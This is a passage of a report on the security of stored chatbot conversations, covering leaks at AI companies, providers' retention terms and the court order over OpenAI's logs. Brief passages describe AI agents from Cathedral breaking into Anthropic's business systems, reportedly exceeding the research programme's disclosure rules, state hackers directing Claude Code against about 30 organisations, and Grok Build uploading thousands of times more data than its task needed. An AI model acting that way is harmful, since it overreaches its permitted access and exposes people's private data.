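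Identities stay useful longer, as Fuchs's case shows. The atomic secrets in the 1944 cables were useless to an American reader by 1949 because the Americans already had them, but the identity of the man who passed them on was still very valuable, since Fuchs was by then a senior physicist at Britain's nuclear research centre. Most of an old archive may be stale, but if storage is cheap and the archive is complete, a thief does not have to know in advance which lines will matter.

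## Leaks and intrusions at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

The known security incidents at AI companies are mostly accidents, break-ins at suppliers and careless handling of data by small apps. For many of them, the only detailed account comes from the affected company. Others have probably happened without being discovered, since intrusions can go unnoticed for years. Marriott took four years to notice the intruders in its reservation system, and ChatGPT is only four years old.

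### OpenAI's software bug and forum intrusion, 2023

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users began to see the titles of strangers' chats. That same month, the British security directors warned that a provider might accidentally expose its store of queries. OpenAI traced the fault to a piece of open-source code. ChatGPT kept account information in a cache, a fast temporary store, so that it didn't have to query its main database for every request. Its servers reached the cache through a pool of shared connections, and each connection returned replies in the order the requests were sent. If a request ended after it was sent but before its reply arrived, the reply stayed in the connection and the next user's request picked it up. Usually the mismatch produced an error, but if the reply was the kind of data the second request expected, ChatGPT displayed it as the second user's own.

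The bug became serious at 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, when a server change by OpenAI sharply increased the number of cancelled requests. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline within hours. Besides chat titles, some users may have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. The bug may also have exposed the names, email and payment addresses, and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active in a nine-hour window. OpenAI announced the payment problem on 24 March, according to ForkLog's *ChatGPT outage exposed subscribers’ payment information*. The company thought that very few people's data had reached a stranger, but could not rule out that the same thing had happened before 20 March.

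The bug would have been nearly useless to a spy, who could not have chosen whose data appeared.

In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of the company's technology from an employee forum. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff that April, but the public did not learn of the breach until July 2024, through a New York Times story syndicated in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Two people familiar with the incident told the Times that the executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. The executives also thought that the hacker was acting privately and, as far as they knew, had no links to another state, and they did not inform the FBI.

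They may have been right about the hacker. But a company cannot easily judge this on its own, because governments sometimes work through contractors and criminals. The FBI could have compared the intrusion with others it knew about. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him. He called the dismissal politically motivated, and the company said his security concerns had not led to it.

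### DeepSeek's open database, January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became famous in January 2025 for a model that rivalled OpenAI's at much lower cost. Researchers at the cloud-security firm Wiz then tested its security. They listed about 30 of its internet-facing addresses, most of which looked harmless, and checked for open ports (numbered entry points on a server) other than the two that websites normally use. Within minutes they found two such ports that led to a database with no password. Anyone could run commands on it from an ordinary browser.

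One table held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in readable text and secret keys for DeepSeek's own services. Wiz only listed what was there, but warned that an attacker might have been able to copy passwords and files from the server. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz published its findings on 29 January (TechTarget, *Wiz reveals DeepSeek database exposed API keys, chat history*), and Fortune (2025) and other outlets covered them within days. Wiz did not report how long the database had been open or whether anyone else had found it first. Intelligence services also scan the internet for open databases, so it would be unsafe to assume that only Wiz had found it.

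DeepSeek stores its users' data in China, where the state can legally obtain it, and an open database made user data accessible to anyone else.

Engineers keep logs like these to find faults, and the chats had ended up in them alongside technical data. A limit on how long users' chat histories are kept might not have applied to the logs. The oldest entry dated from 6 January, at most 23 days before Wiz published, so even a rule deleting logs after 30 days would not have removed any of them. Requiring a password would have prevented the exposure, and keeping chat text out of the logs would have made it much less harmful.

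### Shared chats in search results, summer 2025

ChatGPT users can share a conversation by creating a link to it. In 2025 the sharing menu also had a checkbox that let search engines list the conversation. On 30 July Fast Company reported that Google's results included nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations, some about mental health, relationships and work. The links did not display account names, but users had often typed enough about themselves to be identifiable. OpenAI withdrew the option the next day, calling it a short-lived experiment, and worked with search engines to remove the listings.

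In August the technology news site 404 Media reported that a researcher had already collected nearly 100,000 of the shared conversations. Later that month Forbes found that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's share button had published each one on a page open to search engines without warning the user.

The users had chosen to share the chats, though many clearly did not understand how widely, and no intrusion took place. An intelligence service could have collected the chats with a web crawler, and it would still have them after Google removed them from its search results.

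### The Mixpanel breach, November 2025

OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how developers used its API website. In November 2025 an attacker got into Mixpanel's systems with a phishing text message and exported a set of customer data. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) dated Mixpanel's discovery of the breach to 8 November, while OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) dated it to 9 November.

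The data stolen from Mixpanel covered names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers, operating systems, referring websites and account numbers. The attacker got no prompts, outputs, passwords or payment details. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not hand over the affected data until 25 November, and OpenAI told the public the next day. The attacker therefore had the file for about 17 days before OpenAI learned which customers were in it. On 19 December OpenAI added that the breach also affected some ChatGPT users who had sent in help requests. OpenAI has stopped using Mixpanel.

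A file like this helps attackers choose targets because it shows who builds software on OpenAI's models and which organisations they work for. Attackers can also make a forged email more convincing by including a real account number. OpenAI warned customers to expect phishing.

### Smaller chatbot apps

Many people reach the leading models through apps made by much smaller firms, which send the user's text to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and keep their own copy of the conversation. A user who trusts OpenAI's security is also relying on the security of a firm they may never have heard of.

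In early 2026, 404 Media reported that Chat & Ask AI, a chatbot app with a claimed user base of more than 50 million, had left its database open through a common mistake in configuring Firebase, Google's storage service for apps. A researcher was able to access about 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. The app's maker, the Turkish company Codeway, fixed the fault soon after the researcher reported it. In autumn 2025, the security news site Cybernews reported that a similar lapse at two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had exposed some 43 million messages and 600,000 images and videos from about 400,000 users.

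Companion apps are a particular concern because users confide in them. In 2024, a hacker stole the database of Muah.AI, which let users create sexual partners to chat with. The stolen data linked users' prompts to 1.9 million email addresses, some of which contained the owners' real names. The Scientific American essay on companion apps had warned of a similar danger a year earlier, but here the thief did not need to run the app or persuade anyone to confide in it.

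Chat & Ask AI's 300 million messages came to only about 12 per user, but an attacker interested in a few hundred people needs just their records. These apps are probably the easiest source of stored chats for any intelligence service that lacks the skill to break into a leading provider. Officials and soldiers use them privately, and their employers usually don't know which ones.

### Copies taken on the user's device

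Some thieves take conversations before they reach the provider or after they come back. In July 2024 a software engineer, Pedro José Pereira Vieito, showed that ChatGPT's app for Mac computers stored conversations on the user's machine without encrypting them, so a hacker or a malicious program on that machine could read them. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI offered the app only on its own website, so it did not have to meet the security requirements of Apple's app store. OpenAI issued an update that encrypted the conversations.

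Browser extensions, small programs that add features to a web browser, can read users' conversations with chatbots. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free privacy extension with more than six million users on Google's Chrome browser, had been copying conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other chatbots since July. The extension inserted a script into the chatbot's web page that captured each prompt and reply as it passed between the page and the provider. The extension sent the text to its maker's servers. Browsers update extensions automatically, so people who had installed the tool to hide their location received the copying code without doing anything. Koi said the maker was affiliated with a data broker, a company that trades in personal information.

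The same month another firm, OX Security, described two extensions that imitated a legitimate AI assistant and had about 900,000 users between them. The extensions sent their users' ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations to an outside server every 30 minutes.

Both cases matter to counterintelligence because an intelligence service could buy stolen conversations from a broker through a front company, and the provider would see nothing unusual in its own logs. Zero data retention would not have protected users, because the extensions captured the text in the browser.

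In June 2023 the security firm Group-IB reported that it had found ChatGPT logins on criminal markets, taken from more than 100,000 devices infected with malware that collects saved passwords. A thief who signs in with one of these logins can read everything in the account's history, so a shorter history would limit the loss.

### The theft of OpenAI credentials, May 2026

Attackers also reach AI companies through the free software components that programmers download. In May 2026 someone inserted malware into TanStack, a widely used set of these components, and the malware infected two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), it took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories that the two employees could open. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had reached user data or used the stolen credentials.

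The repositories also held the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps. A device checks the signature to confirm that an app comes from OpenAI, so a thief with the certificates might have made a fake ChatGPT app that passed this check and recorded every conversation. OpenAI found no sign of this, replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. After an earlier incident, it had begun installing settings that would have blocked the infected download, but it was installing them in stages and had not yet reached those two devices.

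### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic, October 2026

On 8 October 2026, AI agents from the security start-up Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through flaws in sales, human resources and IT software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Cathedral was taking part in a programme that lets outside researchers look for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems and report them. Four former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had founded the start-up a few months earlier. Neither company has named the software suppliers or the flaws (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

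According to Cathedral, the agents reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of systems, but said they had not reached source code, model weights (parameters) or customers' conversations with Claude.

서 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] 앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출..."개보위에 정보 유출 신고*, reported that the intrusion exposed data from about 100 accounts of South Korean companies using Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's service for large organisations. The data consisted of names, email addresses, account and organisation numbers, price plans, and figures for usage and spending. A foreign intelligence service could use such a list to identify which firms rely most on Claude and whom to approach there.

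Anthropic noticed the intrusion on 10 October, two days after it began, and cut off access the same day. The public learned of it on 26 October. Anthropic notified South Korea's privacy regulator on 31 October and told affected customers in South Korea and elsewhere on 7 November, four weeks after noticing the intrusion.

Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Cathedral says its agents needed less than 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's account that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, gave up, and turned to a supplier's product. Both accounts could be true if Cathedral counted only the successful attempt. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice. Anthropic says Cathedral broke the programme's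 rules by not disclosing everything it had done, and exaggerated the implications for national security, as Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) also reported.

Cathedral and Anthropic each have a commercial reason for their version of events. Cathedral, a new company that investors value at $1.4 billion, sells security and has contracts with at least three federal agencies. Anthropic's customers trust its product with confidential work. Still, both companies agree that Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal systems through ordinary office software. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic's separation of conversations from business systems seems to have held, although the evidence is Anthropic's own statement.

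If the agents had reached a store of conversations instead, they could have copied all of it within the two days. By the earlier formula, N(R + D), that would be 32 days' worth of conversations under a 30-day retention rule and 1,828 days' worth under five-year retention, about 57 times as much.

Salary records and internal messages could also help a foreign service find employees to recruit, including those with access to conversations. Anthropic obtained Cathedral's written confirmation that it had deleted the data, an assurance a foreign service would not have offered.

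### The recording device at OpenAI, October 2026

On 9 October 2026, a day after Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Tangermann describes the accused as a Saudi national. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had seen no sign of access to its model weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

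The resemblance to Twitter's Saudi insiders should not count for much, because nationality alone is no evidence that a government was involved, and the prosecutors still have to prove their case. US federal and California law bar OpenAI from rejecting job applicants because of their nationality, so the company has to rely on controlling what employees can access. If the accusation is true, the device would have recorded executives' discussions, not users' conversations.

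### Whether a state has taken stored conversations

None of these incidents is publicly known to have given a state the stored conversations of a leading provider's users, but this does not rule out that a state has taken some.

The known intruders at OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to a staff forum, a supplier's analytics file, code repositories and office systems, and in each case the company said the intruder had not reached users' conversations. Anthropic says it has no evidence that anyone besides Cathedral exploited the flaws Cathedral found, but it would have such evidence only if it had kept the right logs. An unnamed Trump administration official told the Washington Post that if a group of beginners could do this, China might not be far behind. The official was speculating about capability and did not claim to know of a theft.

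In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. This shows that they can direct AI agents at well-defended targets, but it is not evidence that they have used them against an AI provider's chat logs.

A successful theft might not have become public for several reasons. OpenAI kept the intrusion into its forum from the public for more than a year. Most US state breach-notification laws apply to specific items such as Social Security or card numbers, so a theft of chat text alone might not oblige a company to tell anyone. European law is broader and generally requires companies to notify a regulator within 72 hours of learning that personal data has leaked, but a theft they never detect would still go unreported.

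Chatbot archives are recent, and an intelligence service could have looked for chatbot users' secrets in older, less well-guarded places. The lack of a publicly known theft therefore only slightly lowers the probability that a service has stolen such an archive.

### What shorter retention and better segregation would have changed

Shorter retention would clearly have helped at the smaller apps, which held whole histories in one open database. Segregation would have helped more often, and it may be why the intruders at OpenAI and Anthropic did not get conversations. Neither would have made much difference to copying on users' own devices.

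| Incident | Would shorter retention have reduced the harm? | Would better segregation have reduced it? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT bug, March 2023 | Slightly: fewer old chat titles to display | Partly, by keeping payment details away from chat data, but the main need was a check that each reply went to the right user |
| OpenAI staff forum, early 2023 | No: the hacker took no conversations | Already in place for the systems that hold the models, though not for discussions about them |
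| Stolen ChatGPT passwords, reported June 2023 | Yes, if old chats had expired | No: the thief logs in as the user |
| ChatGPT's Mac app, July 2024 | No: the files were on the user's computer | No |
| Muah.AI, 2024 | Yes | Yes, by storing prompts apart from email addresses |
| DeepSeek's database, January 2025 | Only with a limit of well under 23 days | Yes, by keeping chats out of technical logs |
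| Shared chats in search results, 2025 | Slightly, if links had expired before others copied them | No: the pages were public |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Perhaps, if the file included old accounts | Yes, by not sending names and email addresses to the supplier |
| Chat & Ask AI, early 2026 | Yes | Yes, with separate access rules for each user's chats |
| Browser extensions, reported December 2025 | No | No |
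| OpenAI credentials, May 2026 | No: no known loss of conversations | Yes, by keeping signing certificates out of code repositories |
| Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026 | No for conversations; perhaps for old customer records | Already in place for conversations, but customer records were within reach of the office software |
| Recording device at OpenAI, October 2026 | No | No |

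## Five-year retention of consumer chats at Anthropic, and what other providers keep

In August 2025 Anthropic raised its retention period from 30 days to five years for consumers who let it train on their conversations. OpenAI sets no limit on how long it keeps the chats that people leave in their ChatGPT accounts.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* introduced a new setting for people on its Free, Pro and Max plans, including when they used Claude Code through those plans. Before the change, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly agreed. The terms for organisations stayed the same, whether they bought a product such as Claude for Work or used the API.

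Existing users saw a pop-up window and had until 8 October 2025 to accept the new terms and choose whether Anthropic could train on their chats. After that date they had to choose before they could go on using Claude. New users chose when they signed up. What happens to a chat now depends on that choice and on what the user does afterwards:

- If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years in the systems that prepare training data.
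- If the user declines, the 30-day period still applies.
- An old chat comes under the new terms only if the user resumes it.
- If the user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days and leaves it out of future training.
- If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, it may keep the text for up to two years, whatever the user chose about training.
- If the user rates a reply or sends a bug report, Anthropic keeps the data associated with it for five years.

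Anthropic does not train on incognito chats, even when a user has the training setting on. If the user later turns the setting off, Anthropic excludes their earlier chats from future training, but it does not say whether it then deletes the copies it has already made.

Anthropic leaves deleted chats out of later training, which presumably requires a record linking each de-identified copy to the original chat. If such a record exists, a thief who stole it along with the copies could identify the users. At OpenAI, deleting a chat no longer removes the copy once OpenAI has separated it from the user's account. This gives users less control than Anthropic's rule does, but a thief who stole the copies would have less information for identifying users. Anthropic could reduce its risk by keeping the linking record in a separate system with its own keys.

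Anthropic's current page says the 30-day period starts when the user deletes a chat, and gives no date on which a saved chat expires automatically. In 2024 Anthropic also told consumers that their chats stayed in their account history until they deleted them, and that a separate period applied to its back-end systems. Someone who declines training therefore avoids the five-year copy, but probably still has a full history stored under their own name.

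Anthropic presented the setting as a choice and required every user to pass a screen about it. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic now uses the chats unless the user turns the setting off. A user who clicked through the screen without reading it agreed to five years of retention. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) called the change "quiet", which seems unfair, since Anthropic also emailed users about it.

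Anthropic argued that real conversations would make later models better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and that models take a long time to develop. This is plausible, because a chat from 2025 may still be useful for a model that starts training in 2027, but it is a better reason to keep chats for two or three years than for five.

Anthropic also said that the chats would help it detect scams and abuse, and make its systems less likely to flag harmless conversations. It already keeps flagged chats for two years under a separate rule, so five-year retention mostly adds ordinary conversations. A classifier needs those to learn what harmless use looks like, but new conversations arrive every day. Older chats are more useful when investigators want to know how long a newly discovered kind of scam has been going on.

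### What six providers keep

The table below compares the consumer terms of six providers. OpenAI's terms come from its *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 18 May, and its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), dated 24 August, which set the same retention periods for chats. Google last updated its Gemini pages in October. Microsoft's and Anthropic's pages are undated but were current in 2026.

Grok's maker, formerly xAI, now calls itself SpaceXSI. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) are dated 27 October, and its consumer FAQ (xAI, 2025) gives more detail on retention. Meta's row is the least certain because it relies on wording that Stanford University researchers collected in May 2025.

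| Provider | Saved chats | After the user deletes a chat | Chats that people review | Longer periods for safety | Training on chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days, except for de-identified copies | No separate period | Yes, for content or accounts that break its rules; no limit stated | On; users can opt out |
| Google, October 2026 | 18 months; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | No period in the Gemini notice | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes the chat | Yes, for security and abuse prevention; no limit stated | On; users can turn it off |
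| Meta, May 2025 | As long as Meta needs them | No period stated | No period stated | Yes, to protect its own or others' interests | On; no clear way to opt out |
| Microsoft, 2026 | 18 months | No period stated | No separate period | No period stated | On in most countries; users can opt out |
| SpaceXSI, October 2026 | As long as the user wishes (2025 page) | Up to 30 days, except for de-identified copies | No separate period | Yes; no limit stated | Signed-in users can opt out |
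| Anthropic, 2026 | Until the user deletes them, plus training copies for up to 5 years | Up to 30 days | No separate period; feedback for 5 years | Up to 2 years for flagged chats, 7 for their scores | On; users can opt out |

According to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*, the 30-day period begins only when the user deletes a chat. A question typed in ChatGPT's first week, in December 2022, is therefore still in the user's account four years later unless they deleted it. Only temporary chats, which users must select before starting, expire without any action. OpenAI may keep a copy of these for up to 30 days, and a temporary chat that the user saves becomes a regular one.

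Meta and Google both offer much shorter storage to users who choose it. Meta has begun rolling out an Incognito Chat mode designed to store no data, according to Axios. If users turn off a Gemini setting called Keep activity, Google holds their new chats with their account for 72 hours and does not train on them. Turning it off also disconnects Gemini from Gmail and other Google Workspace services, which gives people who use Gemini for office work a reason to leave it on. But if users send feedback, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats along with the comment and may keep what it reviews for up to three years.

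Microsoft does not train on the chats of users in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam, or of anyone under 18. It offers no way to opt out of human review. It works with outside research organisations that can help it study conversation logs, for instance to see how people search for extremist content. This research is useful for safety, but it may let more people outside the company read users' conversations.

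SpaceXSI's terms give it a perpetual and irrevocable right to store and use what people type. The company still commits to deleting a chat when the user asks, but the terms let it keep using any copy that survives. People who use Grok without signing in give the company full rights to train on their text where the law permits.

The change from xAI to SpaceXSI also shows that stored chats can pass to a new owner, as British security officials warned in 2023. OpenAI's terms allow it to disclose personal data, including chats, to the other parties in a merger or bankruptcy while they are still examining the deal, and to transfer the data to the successor. Buyers would normally have little reason to read users' conversations, but a foreign intelligence service might have reason to.

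### The Stanford study

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, Jennifer King, Kevin Klyman and three colleagues at Stanford compared the terms of six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies had nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to more specific documents. They also opened a new account with each chatbot and collected the policies linked during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings, for a total of 28 documents from both steps.

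They read these by hand and sorted the provisions into categories, such as how long the company keeps data and who else receives it. Most of the categories came from California's consumer privacy law, and the team added some for AI training, which existing laws do not cover well. A second team member checked each person's sorting. They did not use language models for this because they did not trust them to be accurate.

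The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept ordinary chats indefinitely, while the other three deleted them periodically. Every company appeared to keep at least some chats indefinitely, mainly to investigate abuse or check quality.

Only Microsoft described removing specific personal details, such as names and phone numbers, before training. Companies generally did not train on their business customers' data, but individuals had to ask for the same protection. Four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats, including those of some teenagers who will later apply for security clearances.

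Some of these findings are firmer than others. Amazon's privacy policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot, and their summary table lists Amazon's practice as "Not Specified". The paper's text describes Google as having no clear way to opt out, but the table lists one. Google's current page clearly describes the opt-out. Anthropic announced its change while the paper was being prepared, and the paper reflects it.

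Privacy policies also show what companies allow themselves to do, which may differ from what they do. A company might delete chats sooner than its terms require, or protect them less well than its terms suggest. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* cites reporting by Business Insider in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw details that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the material.

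The policies also gave no detail on how any of the companies stored chats or when they separated them from users' identities. A government department choosing a chatbot for its staff could therefore use public documents to compare how long companies keep chats, but not how they segregate them. Segregation seems to have kept conversations out of reach in the known intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic.

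### Arguments for and against keeping chats

The simplest argument for long retention is that people want their history. Someone who spent a month planning a house renovation with ChatGPT would be annoyed to find the plan gone, and a chatbot that draws on past chats can give more relevant answers. Companies also say that real conversations improve their models in ways that other text does not. Microsoft argues that a wide range of conversations helps Copilot serve regional languages and understand local references. Anthropic says that, for safety, it needs examples of both misuse and ordinary use to tell them apart.

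King and colleagues argue that training on chats by default is a poor way to obtain consent because most people leave default settings alone. They also describe stored chats as a valuable target for hackers and a detailed record of a person's life. They doubt that companies can fully anonymise a conversation, and the re-identification experiments published in 2026 support that doubt. Training adds the risk that a later model will repeat what someone typed. King and colleagues recommend that companies ask users before training on their chats and filter out personal information by default.

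Advertising gives companies another reason to keep chats under users' names. OpenAI uses past chats to choose advertisements for Free and Go users who have personalised advertising turned on. Axios reports that Meta uses conversations with its assistant to personalise content and advertisements, though Meta says it excludes topics such as health, politics and religion from the advertising. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told Axios that without strong privacy protections the incentive to make money from what companies learn from chats "will be hard to resist".

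These purposes need different kinds of data. Training doesn't need names, but an account history is useful only if it stays linked to its owner. Abuse investigators also need names, but mostly for recent chats and the small share that a classifier has flagged. None of these purposes requires a provider to keep every named chat until the user deletes it.

Google used to store search queries linked to an account indefinitely, but in 2020 it changed the default to 18 months. Google and Microsoft now also keep chatbot conversations for 18 months, which suggests that a commercial product can have a fixed expiry date. Gemini users can choose a longer period.

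Commercial customers usually get stricter limits on data retention than consumers, but since June 2026 Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its most capable models on every platform.

### How much the actual periods expose

The earlier formula for a one-off theft, N × R, applies only once an archive has had time to fill up, and Anthropic's five-year archive has not. If a user allowed training on 8 October 2025, the training copies of their new chats covered 423 days by 5 December 2026. A thief would by then get about 14 times as much as under a 30-day rule, compared with 61 times once the archive is full. The first of these copies are not due for deletion until the second half of 2030.

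The table shows how many days of one person's chats a thief could copy if that person used the service steadily and never deleted anything. The ChatGPT row is for someone who joined at its launch on 30 November 2022.

| Stored data | December 2026 | December 2030 | Linked to the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Keep activity off | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Gemini and Copilot, default settings | 548 | 548 | Yes |
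| Claude, de-identified training copies | 423 | 1,826 | Not directly |
| ChatGPT, saved history | 1,466 | 2,927 | Yes |

The ChatGPT history is already 2.7 times as long as Gemini's, and by 2030 it will be more than five times as long if neither company changes its terms. It also includes the user's name, which makes it more useful to an intelligence service than Claude's training copies. Claude's account histories probably grow in the same way as ChatGPT's. So for most consumers, deleting old chats would do more than opting out of training to reduce what a thief could learn about them.

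An intruder who stays for a month collects 30 more days of chats than each row shows, which makes the smallest figure 11 times as large but barely changes the largest.

An 18-month limit does not protect short-lived secrets such as the trade official's negotiating position, which matters for only six months. Google's three-month option would halve the useful negotiating material a thief could copy.

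The retention periods in the table don't show how much data a provider collects each day. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported a test in which Grok Build, a programming tool, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much as necessary. After complaints, Elon Musk, chief executive of the company, then called SpaceXAI, promised to delete all the user data it had received up to that point. Over-collection on that scale would matter more than any difference between the retention periods, since three days of such uploads could hold more of a customer's private files than years of ordinary chats.

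## The court order that stopped OpenAI deleting chats

A court can override a provider's retention periods, as happened to OpenAI in a dispute with news publishers. On 27 December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training AI models on its work without permission. Eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom, brought similar suits. The publishers also claim that ChatGPT reproduces their articles for people who have not paid for them. To prove this, they needed to see what ChatGPT had told its users, so the conversations of people not involved in the case became evidence.

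### The order of 13 May 2025

OpenAI told the Times's lawyers in February 2024 that it deleted some conversations under its privacy policies. According to OpenAI, the newspaper did not object for ten months. In January 2025 the publishers asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, to make OpenAI keep everything. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats users had told it to delete. By May she thought the company had still not answered, and the publishers had told her that it was deleting a significant number of conversations.

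On 13 May Wang (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs (its records of prompts and replies) that it would otherwise delete, until she decided otherwise. OpenAI had to do this even if the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. When OpenAI asked her to reconsider, Wang (2025) returned to a hypothetical she had raised in January, in which someone uses ChatGPT to get round the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the chats that show it. If many people did that, the surviving chats would understate how much ChatGPT copies.

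OpenAI (2025) took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, on 3 June. It argued that the publishers had no evidence of users deleting chats for this reason, and that it already kept tens of billions of conversations that they could sample. It also said that full compliance would take months of engineering. The objection seems strongest for companies that use the API, which cannot pick out incriminating records to delete because OpenAI removes all API logs on a fixed schedule. Wang kept the order in force for them too.

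According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, the Team plan for small organisations, and API customers without a zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, the Edu version for universities, or API customers with ZDR, for whom there was nothing to preserve. Wang confirmed at a hearing on 27 May that the order did not cover Enterprise. OpenAI says it does not control Enterprise logs because each customer's administrators decide how long to keep them.

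Under the order, a small defence supplier on the Team plan could no longer delete its chats, while a large one on Enterprise still could. Neither could have predicted this from OpenAI's published retention periods, in which OpenAI promised both of them deletion within 30 days.

### Deleted chats still in storage

OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) requires the company to keep what it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI says this leaves a limited amount of data from April to September 2025. The data probably starts in April because chats that users deleted in mid-April were still within their 30-day period when Wang issued her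 order.

Neither the court nor OpenAI has given a date for deleting this material. On 5 December 2026, a chat due for deletion on 13 May 2025 was 571 days overdue.

OpenAI stores the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team can open, and says it uses the data only to meet legal obligations. This separation is good practice and probably protects the chats from most employees. But apart from API logs, the system holds only chats that people deleted or started in temporary mode so that they would disappear. An intelligence service looking for affairs, debts and indiscretions would find them more often there than in ordinary account histories, which are full of routine chats about things like recipes and homework.

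The October order also requires OpenAI, by agreement, to keep preserving chats from accounts associated with about 90 website domains that the publishers named, wherever the users are. Most of the domains belong to obscure news sites, but one belongs to the Deccan Herald, a daily newspaper in southern India. If a reporter there has one of those accounts and deletes a chat, it disappears from the reporter's screen but OpenAI keeps a copy. The list of domains is in the public court file, so an intelligence service can read it.

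### Twenty million conversations

The publishers still had to get permission to read any chats. OpenAI said it could not simply search its archive for their articles. In a brief of 10 December, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses logs before moving them to long-term offline storage, which leaves little visible except details such as the date of each conversation. The two sides therefore agreed to use a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and accepted 20 million.

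OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over the matches. The publishers and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would contain their material, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. For questions about how people use ChatGPT generally, OpenAI offered statistics from automated classifiers, so that the publishers would not have to read anyone's chats. The publishers wanted the whole sample, and in a joint letter to Wang they called OpenAI's concern for privacy "simply a pretext" (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

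Wang sided with the publishers in an order dated 7 November 2025 and again on 3 December. She reasoned that even chats with no news in them were relevant, because OpenAI's defence relies partly on the many other things people do with ChatGPT. She thought users were protected well enough because the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order would limit who could see it and how they could use it. On 4 December she told OpenAI to give the same logs to the book authors who were also suing it.

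Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. OpenAI had cited a 2010 appeal ruling that a judge should not give a regulator thousands of wiretapped conversations without first picking out the relevant ones. Stein rejected the comparison, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). He thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy because they had "voluntarily disclosed" their chats to OpenAI, as Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) reported.

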